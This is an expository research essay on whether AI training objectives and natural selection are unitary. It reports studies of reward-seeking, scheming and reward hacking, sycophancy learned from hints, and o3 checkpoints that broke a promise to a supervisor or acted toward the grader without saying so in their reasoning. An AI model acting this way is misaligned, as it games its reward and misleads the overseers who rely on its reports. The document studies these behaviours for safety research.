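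Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, applied the method to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Researchers normally tune the settings of such training from one run to the next, whereas this system tunes them during the run. The team trained groups of eight copies of a model with 4 billion parameters on logic puzzles and selected them by their scores on 229 separate puzzles. The results below are accuracies on a third set of puzzles, averaged over the last fifth of training:

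| Method | Well-tuned initial settings | Poor initial settings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, average of eight | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Independent runs, best of eight by selection score | 78.0% | 45.9% |
| Copying between runs, average of eight | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying and changing settings, average of eight | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Picking the best of eight finished runs worked about as well as selecting throughout training when the settings were well tuned. With poor settings, selection was much more powerful when it happened repeatedly and training could build on each choice. Picking the best finished run added only 5 points to the average, while copying during training added 29 and changing the settings added another 6.

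The system could also change the reinforcement-learning algorithm and how it sampled tasks. A network in the final population could therefore have ancestors that had maximized different functions, even though the system selected them all by one validation score.

### How much selection can do

Choosing among finished runs is a weak form of selection. Suppose a training recipe produces some trait in one run out of 1,000. If developers make 64 independent runs, the chance that any of them has the trait is about 6%, so even a perfect test will usually find nothing to select. More generally, picking one run of 64 can make a trait at most 64 times as likely as it would be in a single run. One bit of information is enough to decide between two equally likely options, so choosing one of 64 ($2^6$) runs supplies at most 6 bits, and fewer if the tests are noisy.

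Repeated selection raises the limit. In the translation experiment, 32 networks each trained for 400,000 steps and could copy a peer every 2,000 steps, which makes 200 rounds. In each round, a network was compared with one random peer and either copied it or didn't. Each decision supplies at most one bit to the line of descent that ends in the chosen network. The final choice among the 32 supplies 5 more, for a maximum of 205 bits.

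Gradient descent uses far more information than developers do when they choose among runs. Each of those 400,000 steps moved every parameter in a direction calculated from the training examples. Reinforcement learning gets less from each example, but still more than choosing among runs does. One step in training Nemotron 3 Super used 4,096 answers, and if each had only a right-or-wrong score, the scores could supply up to 4,096 bits. That is nearly 700 times the 6-bit limit for choosing one run of 64. The real amounts are lower in both cases, but developers who only choose among runs can't specify a model's behaviour in nearly as much detail as gradient descent can.

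Bits measure how narrowly a choice can pick out an outcome, not how much the outcome matters. Restoring the old GPT-4o was a choice between two versions, so it conveyed at most one bit, but it changed the assistant that 500 million people were using every week.

The calculation also assumes that developers only choose among trained models, when they can change the training too. Anthropic's staff worked out which environments had taught a model to write notes to a reviewer and changed them, rather than repeating the three days of training until they happened to get a model without the habit. A repair like that can remove a behaviour that would otherwise appear in every run, which choosing among runs can't do. Natural selection has no equivalent, because it can only favour variants that already exist and can't trace a defect to its cause.

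Deliberate design also lets developers accept a temporary loss for a later gain. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) criticizes the original population based training method as greedy, because it keeps whichever network is ahead at the moment. Lowering the step size often brings a quick improvement, so the method tends to lower it too soon. People who tune training by hand often keep the step size high for much longer and end up with a better network.

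Developers' foresight is fallible, though. OpenAI's staff added the thumbs-up signal deliberately, knowing that each reward signal has quirks, but didn't predict its effect when combined with the other changes.

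## Experiments on what mixed rewards teach: one goal or many

Researchers can't tell from a list of training rewards whether a model has learned a separate drive for each kind of task or one drive that works for all of them, so they have to study the trained model.

### Three kinds of motive that fit the reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post by Mallen and Shlegeris, treats a model's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the network that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to reward. Some patterns are motivations, which favour actions that the model predicts will produce a certain result. That result can be as large as gaining long-term power or as small as closing every open bracket. A model can therefore have motivations without an overall goal.

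The post's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a reward model's score. Suppose some of the tests are wrong. An agent that only wants correct programs loses points on those tests, so the motive its developers intended isn't the one that earns the most. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could earn the maximum:

- Fitness-seekers pursue their own selection, or something that leads very directly to it. The most familiar kind is the reward-seeker, which satisfies the wrong tests too.
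- Schemers aim for a high score because their real goal depends on having influence after training.
- A patchwork of narrow drives, or "kludge", might combine a drive to pass tests, a drive to please the reward model and some habits that serve no goal at all.

Schemers, fitness-seekers and patchworks can all behave identically on the training tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to try to gain power after training, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. They think fitness-seekers are somewhat likely to keep following whatever selection pressures they meet. A patchwork's behavior depends entirely on its parts, and it may continue to behave much as it did in training.

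The categories don't correspond neatly to "one goal" and "many goals", because a schemer can have different goals in different contexts. Claude 3 Opus, for example, has schemed to protect animal welfare in some settings and its own long-run harmlessness in others, though it rarely schemes. Mallen and Shlegeris think many people conclude too quickly that a scheming model must have the same long-term goal in every context.

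### Why variety might favour a general motive

If developers use only a few reward functions, a patchwork needs only a few drives, and two would be enough for the coding agent. But narrow drives help little in a new environment they don't fit. If the model can still work out what would score well there, training strengthens whatever led it to do so, and a general motive such as reward-seeking is a good candidate. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to pretraining, where a general pattern improves predictions on many texts and a memorized passage on only one.

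A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose each environment has its own narrow drive with a strength of 10, and a general motive starts with a strength of 1 everywhere. Both produce rewarded answers. Each success adds 1 unit of strength, split between the two in proportion to their current strengths. The narrow drive grows only through successes in its own environment, whereas the general motive grows through successes in all of them. After 1,000 successes, divided equally among the environments, the general motive has the following share of the total strength in each:

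| Number of environments | General motive's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | about 70% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 99% |

Every row uses the same amount of training. With one environment, the general motive never grows relative to the narrow drive, because training reinforces each in proportion to its initial strength. With a hundred environments, training reinforces each narrow drive very little.

*Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern from a more careful toy model. The less likely reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be for that reasoning to dominate. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

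If this is right, an outer objective that rewards many things could teach a more unitary goal than one that rewards a single thing. That would count against the hope that a messy mixture of rewards will at least prevent a model from pursuing a single unintended aim.

However, the calculation assumes that a success in one environment strengthens the general motive equally in every other environment. If a success strengthened it only in the environment where it occurred, the share would be 9% in every row. The calculation also assumes that the general motive does as well as the narrow ones, but a model that reasons about its grader may be slower than one with a good habit. Training can also only strengthen what the model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever discovering some of the cheats that would have raised their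 reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what pretraining gave them.

### A Price equation for reinforcement learning

The argument about variety treats training as a process that makes some traits more common and others rarer. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact equation for this change. Let $s_t(x,a)$ score how strongly answer $a$ to prompt $x$ shows some trait at step $t$, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T_t$ is the average score over the model's answers. A training step changes the probability of each answer by a factor of

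$$\omega_t(x,a) = \frac{\Pr_{t+1}(x,a)}{\Pr_t(x,a)}$$

A value of 1.2 means the answer became 20% more probable. $\omega_t$ averages 1 under the old probabilities because the probabilities sum to one before and after the step.

To get the new trait level, one can average the new scores over the old answers, weighting each by $\omega_t$. With $\Delta s_t$ for any change in an answer's own score, the change in the trait level is

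$$\Delta T_t = \mathrm{E}\left[\omega_t\,(s_t + \Delta s_t)\right] - \mathrm{E}[s_t]$$

Since $\mathrm{E}[\omega_t] = 1$, the last term equals $\mathrm{E}[\omega_t]\,\mathrm{E}[s_t]$, and so

$$\Delta T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathrm{E}\left[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t\right]$$

This is the Price equation, with an answer in place of an organism, $\omega_t$ in place of reproductive success relative to the average, and the trait score in place of gene frequency. The first term is selection and the second is transmission. The transmission term is zero for traits of the output, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it. It can be nonzero for traits of the model's internal activity, since the same text may produce different activity after an update.

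Suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and one step makes each of them 1.2 times as probable. The average of $\omega_t s_t$ is then 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. The covariance is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, so flattery rises from 20% to 24%.

The derivation works for a single reward, a weighted sum of rewards or a reward that changes at every step, because each affects the trait only through $\omega_t$. It also works for training without a reward, such as supervised fine-tuning. Finding that a trait obeys the Price equation is therefore no evidence that the objective behind it is unitary, in training or in biology.

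The equation does show what researchers have to measure when rewards are mixed. If the mix of prompts is fixed, $\omega_t$ averages 1 within each environment, so the selection term is just an average over environments:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) = \sum_k q_k\,\mathrm{Cov}_k(\omega_t, s_t)$$

where $q_k$ is environment $k$'s share of the prompts. Suppose flattery rises by 6 percentage points in chat and falls by 2 in coding. With equal shares, the average rises by 2 points. It would also rise by 2 points if flattery increased by 2 in both. The first model is acquiring a trait bound to one context and the second a general one, but the overall trait level doesn't distinguish them.

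### Traits that the reward never mentions

Soubki and colleagues use the equation to study "trait hitchhiking", in which training changes a trait that the reward doesn't target. They compare it to the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes, which were bred for tameness but also developed floppy ears and curled tails within a few generations. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, the reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality. A trait still spread if it was more common among high-quality answers and declined if it was less common among them.

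Their main language-model experiment concerned sycophancy. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic using a group-relative method like GRPO. Except in a control condition, each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested. This hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each condition had three runs with different random seeds, and each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight answers per question.

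To measure sycophancy, the team asked 512 other questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and checked whether the model's answer followed the hint. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Sycophancy was near zero for the control and for models trained on hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. In every condition, the final change given by the Price equation, averaged over seeds, was within 0.033 of the measured change.

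The results make sense if the model learned whatever earned reward. With four options, as in the team's sample question, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is useless, while one that is right 50% of the time is a good shortcut for a model that struggles with arithmetic. Following the hint was therefore a way of earning the reward, not quite a by-product like a fox's floppy ears, and it looked like a separate trait only once the hints became unreliable. The close match with the equation is less surprising than it may seem, because the equation is an identity, but it does show that researchers can estimate the equation's terms well from samples of a real model's answers.

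Soubki and colleagues found a similarly close match inside a model. They tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 steps of training on grade-school mathematics. Features that initially accompanied right answers mostly became more active, and those that accompanied wrong answers mostly became less active. These changes levelled off after three to five steps, while accuracy kept improving. The correlation between the estimated and measured changes was 0.98. The team froze the layers that produced these features, which kept the transmission term at zero but would often be impractical in ordinary training.

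### From accounting to prediction

The Price equation accounts for a change once both versions of the model exist, and Soubki and colleagues are clear that it doesn't forecast a whole training run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt at forecasting. Suppose a share $\pi$ of answers shows some behaviour, and their rewards are on average $g$ standard deviations above those of the alternatives. Because GRPO's advantages average zero in each group, the behaviour's mean advantage is $g(1-\pi)$. The report takes the push towards a behaviour to be proportional to its share times its mean advantage, which gives

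$$g\,\pi\,(1-\pi)$$

This is $0.25g$ for a behaviour that appears in half of all answers, and about $0.01g$, or a twenty-fifth as much, for one that appears in 1%. Rarity does not slow a gene variant with a constant fitness advantage in this way, because selection multiplies the variant's odds by the same factor each generation, however rare it is. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point affects later reinforcement learning, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics in its own toy model.

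The Beam team compared predicted with actual gains across 318 training runs. Predictions were more accurate when they combined a behaviour's prevalence after supervised fine-tuning with its advantage under the reward. The starting model mattered, as Google DeepMind found for Gemini, but the prevalence of some alignment-relevant behaviours still changed greatly during reinforcement learning.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare them numerically. The team, which also included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models.

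The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The compute condition matters because splitting the same compute among more environments gives each narrow drive less practice, as in the table above. Adding environments and compute together would leave the old drives with as much practice as before. The framework gives the argument from variety a firmer mathematical basis, but experiments on large models are needed to show whether they become reward-seekers.

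### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, though the two are easy to confuse. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A well-known game-playing agent hacked its reward by steering a boat in circles to collect points, which its designers hadn't intended. It couldn't seek reward because it had no concept of it. A coding model, on the other hand, might seek reward without hacking it if it decides not to fake a test result because it expects the grader to notice. From the outside, this looks like good behaviour.

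Researchers therefore can't measure reward-seeking by counting cheats. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead changed what a model believed about its grader and looked at whether its behaviour followed. The method, which Apollo Research and OpenAI developed together, has three steps:

1. Write thousands of fictional news articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewards one coding style and some other authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might like list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users like ordinary loops.
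2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use the style. If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 40 percentage points.

The documents include a second authority because, if they described only the grader's taste, a model whose goal was to help its users might treat that taste as the users' own.

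The documents go into training because a model might recognize a claim about graders in its prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other kinds of task, the version meant to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The team attributes this to that version being weakly trained and to the original model already favouring the grader.

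They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in its reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. The team's shorter account for OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that Redwood had independently judged Kimi to have absorbed the hacking less deeply.

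### Reward-seeking during a run of o3

In their main experiment, Højmark and colleagues used four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law on programming style.

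The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to every authority in the documents. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and mixed on ordinary agentic programming and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma.

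The promise task measured honesty as well as style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish the job without it. A new set of documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The early and late checkpoints broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Gap |
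|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late checkpoint believed that the grader valued honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early checkpoint did, so it wasn't simply less honest. A narrow drive to finish coding tasks by any means could explain the 87%, which was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents. It can't easily explain the fall to 9%, because in that condition the leaders wanted the task finished and only the grader preferred honesty. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in both conditions, but that wouldn't produce a gap between them. The gap was also small early and large late in a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports.

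On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but mentioned graders in 30–32%, so reading the model's reasoning would have missed some of this behavior.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more responsive to its grader, but weaker evidence for the argument from variety. The checkpoints come from one run and differ in how much training they had, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more kinds of reward from the effect of more reward of the same kinds. The results also don't show that o3 had a single goal. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, since the same model might think about graders while programming and about users' satisfaction while chatting.

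### No such effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports that an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 did not reproduce the effect. Olmo 3's published checkpoints include versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The differences between the two models could matter. Olmo 3 has at most 32 billion parameters and almost certainly had far less reinforcement learning than o3. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with both the amount of such training and a model's awareness of its own situation. If a model has never formed a clear idea of a grader, the documents have no such idea to change.

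The fine-tuning was also different. Højmark and colleagues adjusted all of o3's parameters, whereas vigji trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Adapters alone can't explain the different results, because Højmark's team used them on gpt-oss-120b and found large gaps. A more serious possibility is that a model learns the documents but doesn't recall them while programming. Højmark and colleagues saw low recall on some of their tasks, and a model that doesn't recall what its grader rewards will show no gap, whatever its motives.

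The result for Olmo 3 is also less surprising given that Kimi K2.5, a far larger model, had a gap of only 2 points before Redwood trained it to hack. The gap evidently varies widely between developers' models. So training on checkable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking that this method can detect, and the trend in o3 may depend on features of OpenAI's training that other developers don't share. Varying the number of environments while keeping everything else the same would be a much better test than comparing two companies' models.

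### Drives that stay in one context and drives that spread

The clearest example of a context-bound drive comes from Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), in which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* cites one of them as a fairly natural case of a model that cares about reward hacking when it is programming but behaves well in chat. The split-persona argument predicts this pattern, which tests run only in chat would miss.

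Højmark and colleagues, however, cite the same Anthropic study as evidence that training on overt cheating increases misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect in openly documented runs, including one with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. The effect was greater in a setting where the model reasoned about the hack. Training that rewards cheating can thus make an Olmo model misbehave more broadly, even though vigji found no sign that Olmo 3's ordinary training had made it a reward-seeker.

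How far a drive spreads depends partly on why the model acted as it did. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes a high reward as both improving the model's skill at the behaviour and strengthening the motive behind it, at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on. Both effects then carry over to other tasks in proportion to their similarity to the original. On this view, two models that gave the same answer for different reasons could earn the same reward and learn different motives.

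Developers use this in a technique called inoculation prompting. They change the instructions during training to match what the reward encourages, for example by telling the model that it may exploit a faulty test. Exploiting the test is then obedience rather than deceit. Højmark and colleagues describe the technique as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects elsewhere. It fits the experiments on insecure code, where explicitly asking for such code prevented the wider misbehaviour. In both cases, what the model learned depended on the prompt as well as the scoring rule.

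The order of tasks may also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 different training histories, and then observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They point to salient features as a driver of what the agents pursued. In the earlier maze example, a bright colour might well be more salient than the shape of a door.

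Desirable traits can spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, published by OpenAI in 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded truthfulness, openness to correction and similar traits in realistic scenarios. Their models improved on a broad range of alignment tests outside those scenarios. Rewarding one set of behaviours in a limited set of situations can therefore influence much more of a model's conduct than the share of training prompts carrying that reward would suggest.

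OpenAI didn't release the environments or data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open OpenAI model, for 100 steps with GRPO, using 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, or 51,200 answers in total. The model improved in subject areas left out of training and on general alignment tests. It also became harder to corrupt with prompts that asked it to play a malicious character.

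The same recipe had much weaker effects on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to improve those models, which also had less room for improvement. If so, how far a reward component's effects spread depends on the model being trained as well as on the component's weight in the objective.

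## The cases and natural selection compared

The five tests give different verdicts on natural selection and on each kind of training. A picture classifier with fixed labels serves as a baseline:

| Process | One number? | One content? | Fixed over time? | Independent of the learner? | One selecting process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Only relative | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
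| Picture classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| InstructGPT's reinforcement learning | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| One phase of pretraining | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeated human feedback | Within a round | No | No | No | No |
| Many environments with checkable rewards | Yes | No | Only with a fixed task mix | Mostly | No |
| AlphaStar's league | Only relative | Mostly | Rules yes, opponents no | No | No |
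| GPT-4o update, including its release | No | No | No | Doubtful | No |

The entries concern particular traits and answers. At the level of "reproduce" or "score well", nearly every entry would be a yes.

Natural selection passes the content test but fails the constancy test. Both results apply at the same level of description, because the content test concerns units, and the unit is still surviving offspring when the value of a trait such as dark colouring changes with the surroundings. The number of surviving offspring is only relative because fitness compares contemporaries. Selection is mostly one process because genes in the same nucleus usually benefit from the same outcomes, although mitochondrial genes may benefit from different ones.

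Developers also choose among versions of a classifier, but usually by accuracy on new pictures, which is close to what the loss measures. InstructGPT's developers chose its weights using ratings and test scores that were not part of the formula. One version of Llama 2 would get the same entries as InstructGPT, because it switched between reward models by a fixed rule that gave each answer one number. In pretraining, every token's loss has the same unit, but developers decide how many tokens come from each source, and changing the mix can change which of two models has the lower loss.

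Checkable rewards don't always measure correctness alone. *Observe-R1* (2025) notes that even DeepSeek-R1's rewards covered both accuracy and format. A right answer usually earns the same reward whichever policy wrote it, though length bonuses and difficulty-based sampling can depend on the current policy. AlphaStar's reward was mostly for winning, with extra terms for resembling human play, and its win rate is defined only relative to a set of opponents. GPT-4o is marked "doubtful" because OpenAI changed its release criteria in response to that particular model, though users' ratings of a given answer may not have depended on the model.

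Training with a fixed reward thus passes the tests of constancy and independence, which natural selection fails, but it often fails the test of content, which natural selection passes. Training with repeated feedback fails all three tests.

### Does the process climb any single function?

A process could fail several of these tests and still improve a single quantity at every step, even one that nobody has written down. A stricter mathematical test is whether the updates follow the gradient of any function.

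Let $F(\theta)$ be the average update at parameters $\theta$, leaving aside noise and any memory of earlier steps. If $F$ is the slope of a smooth function $f$, then $F_i = \partial f/\partial\theta_i$. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j} = \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The matrix of the update's derivatives must therefore be symmetric. Conversely, if the matrix is symmetric everywhere on a simply connected space (one where any loop can shrink to a point), a suitable $f$ exists.

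Suppose one player controls $x$ and tries to raise $xy$, while another controls $y$ and tries to lower it. Their updates are $(y, -x)$, and the matrix of derivatives is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entries differ, so no function has these updates as its slope. In very small steps, $x^2+y^2$ changes at a rate of $2xy - 2yx = 0$, so the players circle the origin. Starting from $(1, 0)$, they pass through $(0, -1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ before returning to the start. With a step size of 0.1, they spiral outwards, and $x^2+y^2$ grows by 1% per step.

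*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) analyses this game with the roles swapped, so the players circle the other way. It splits the matrix for any such game into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the players are in effect descending one shared function. An important application is the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Neither network's loss is a useful guide to image quality.

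A fixed weighted sum of losses passes the test. Each loss contributes a symmetric matrix, and fixed weights keep the total symmetric, however much the gradients conflict. Weights that depend on the learner usually break the symmetry. If the weight on $L_1$ is $w(\theta)$ and the weight on $L_2$ is $1-w(\theta)$, the matrix gains terms of the form

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial (L_1-L_2)}{\partial\theta_i}$$

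which needn't stay the same when $i$ and $j$ trade places. ASTOR, which shifts its mixture of tasks according to how the policy is doing, has weights of this kind.

GRPO's weights also depend on the learner, but the multiplier for each prompt depends only on the success rate $p$ on that prompt, so the extra term is proportional to $(\partial p/\partial\theta_i)(\partial p/\partial\theta_j)$, which is symmetric. This symmetry also explains why Davis and Recht could find a fixed function behind the algorithm. In the full algorithm, though, the formula that the computer differentiates changes from batch to batch. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which an update gains nothing further once it has moved an answer's probability too far from what it was when the policy wrote the batch.

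A refitted reward model passes between refits, because its scores stay still. If refits come so quickly that the reward always matches people's current wishes, the result depends on how those wishes respond to the policy. With one parameter the test is trivial, since a matrix with a single entry is always symmetric. Now give a chatbot two, the average number of emojis $\theta_1$ and of jokes $\theta_2$ in a reply. Suppose jokes make people want more emojis, while emojis make them want fewer jokes, and each update moves the policy a little towards what they currently want:

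$$F = (1 + 0.5\,\theta_2 - \theta_1,\;\; 1 - 0.5\,\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

The off-diagonal entries are 0.5 and −0.5, so the test fails and the updates aren't the slope of any function. The policy still settles, spiralling in to 1.2 emojis and 0.4 jokes. Its distance from that point shrinks throughout, so there is still a quantity that improves steadily.

For league play, let $\phi(v,w)$ be the result of learner $v$ against learner $w$, where $v$ tries to raise it and $w$ to lower it. The two cross derivatives are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the matrix is symmetric only if both are zero. Then $\phi$ is a term in $v$ plus a term in $w$, so it is a ranked game in the sense of Balduzzi and colleagues. Two learners therefore pass the test only if the game between them has no cyclic part. AlphaStar's main agents came fairly close because they formed few cycles, but the league as a whole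 did not. The league's updates also depended on history because it included frozen players.

Even a fixed reward doesn't guarantee a pass. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examine agents that value a reward less the later it comes, multiplying it by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. The correct gradient also shrinks the updates for later decisions by the same factor, but common software omits this. In one example, an agent earns a reward of 1 if it makes the right choice twice running, with probabilities $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and $\sigma(\theta_2)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. The usual update is

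$$\left(\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2),\;\; \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)\right)$$

The update's cross derivatives differ by the factor $\gamma$, so the test fails unless $\gamma = 1$. The failure is fairly harmless in this example because, when $\gamma$ is above zero, both parts of the update still raise the chance of earning the reward, and only their relative sizes are wrong. The plain symmetry test therefore rejects some processes that climb a function, because it relies on one particular way of measuring step size.

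### When natural selection climbs a function

The same difficulty arises in biology. The replicator equation, the standard model of selection, is

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

where $x_i$ is the share of type $i$, $\dot x_i$ its rate of change, $f_i$ its fitness and $\bar f$ the average fitness. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, give an example with two types, A with a payoff of 0 and B with a payoff of 1. B simply takes over. Yet the cross derivatives are $-x_A$ and 0, so the plain test fails.

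The remedy is a different measure of distance, the Shahshahani metric, which divides the square of a change in a type's share by that share. A small change then counts about seven times as much for a type at 1% as for a type at 50%. With this metric, the replicator equation is steepest ascent on $V$ whenever fitness has a potential, a function $V$ with $f_i = \partial V/\partial x_i$. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) states this theorem and adds that $V$ rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, so it can't fall. A potential exists if the share of type $i$ affects the fitness of type $j$ exactly as much as the share of $j$ affects the fitness of $i$.

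If types meet in pairs and both partners always gain equally, $V$ is half the average fitness. In other cases it can be something quite different. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, describe a type A that does worse as it becomes common, competing with a type B of constant fitness. Let A's fitness be $2 - 0.4p$, where $p$ is its share, and B's be 1.8. Selection then takes A from rarity to half the population:

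| A's share | Average fitness | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 1.800 | 1.800 |
| 25% | 1.825 | 1.838 |
| 50% | 1.800 | 1.850 |

Average fitness rises and then falls back to where it began, while $V$ rises throughout. A's fitness depends on how common A is, so selection here fails the test of independence from the learner, but it still climbs a single function, $V$. Selection between two types always climbs a single function, as does training a policy with one parameter, because only one quantity changes in each case.

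With three or more types, it may not. Legacci and colleagues show that every finite game splits into a part with a potential and a "harmonic" part, in which the players' incentives conflict. In a purely harmonic game, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Some cyclic games, such as rock-paper-scissors, are purely harmonic.

How often real selection has a single objective depends on ecology. *Frequency dependence 3.0* (Metz and Geritz, 2016) examines when types can be ranked by which can invade a population of which. They can be ranked this way only if the population's effect on its surroundings can be summarized by one number that shifts every type's prospects in the same direction. Competition for a single food can meet this condition. If one type needs 5 units of food to replace itself and another needs 3, the first leaves 5 units uneaten. The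 second can grow on that and eat it down to 3, so the first dies out. Selection then has an objective of a sort, which is to minimize the food left over. With two foods, each type may need less of one and more of the other, and the ranking can disappear. Metz and Geritz call models with such a ranking "exceedingly rare" among realistic ones.

Their question is which types can replace which, while the symmetry test is about the path a population takes. Birch distinguishes four kinds of claim that selection maximizes something and argues that none implies any of the others. Grafen's result that individuals act as if they maximize inclusive fitness therefore doesn't show that selection moves a population toward higher values of any quantity.

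### Redescribing any process as having one objective

One can always describe a process as having a single objective. Reinforcement learning promotes whatever gets reinforced, and natural selection promotes whatever reproduces. Described this way, AlphaStar's league is as unitary as a picture classifier, so the comparison above may seem beside the point.

The objection also has a mathematical version. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) discusses theories on which the brain minimizes some function by steepest descent. Which direction is steepest depends on the metric, the way distance is measured. In a space of $n$ parameters, choosing a metric means choosing $n(n+1)/2$ separate functions, or 55 for ten parameters. For any process that settles at a stable point, one can find a function that falls along the way and a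 metric that makes the process steepest descent on that function, except perhaps at the end point. This can be done for the chatbot with emojis and jokes, using distance from its end point as the function. Surace and colleagues warn that, with so much freedom, a claim of steepest descent predicts little unless something independent constrains the metric.

But no choice of metric makes the motion of the players who circle the origin steepest ascent. Under any metric, steepest ascent increases its function whenever it moves, so it can't return to where it started. Saying that a process climbs some unspecified function therefore implies at least that it won't cycle. The description "whatever gets reinforced" doesn't rule out cycling, since the circling players are reinforced at every step.

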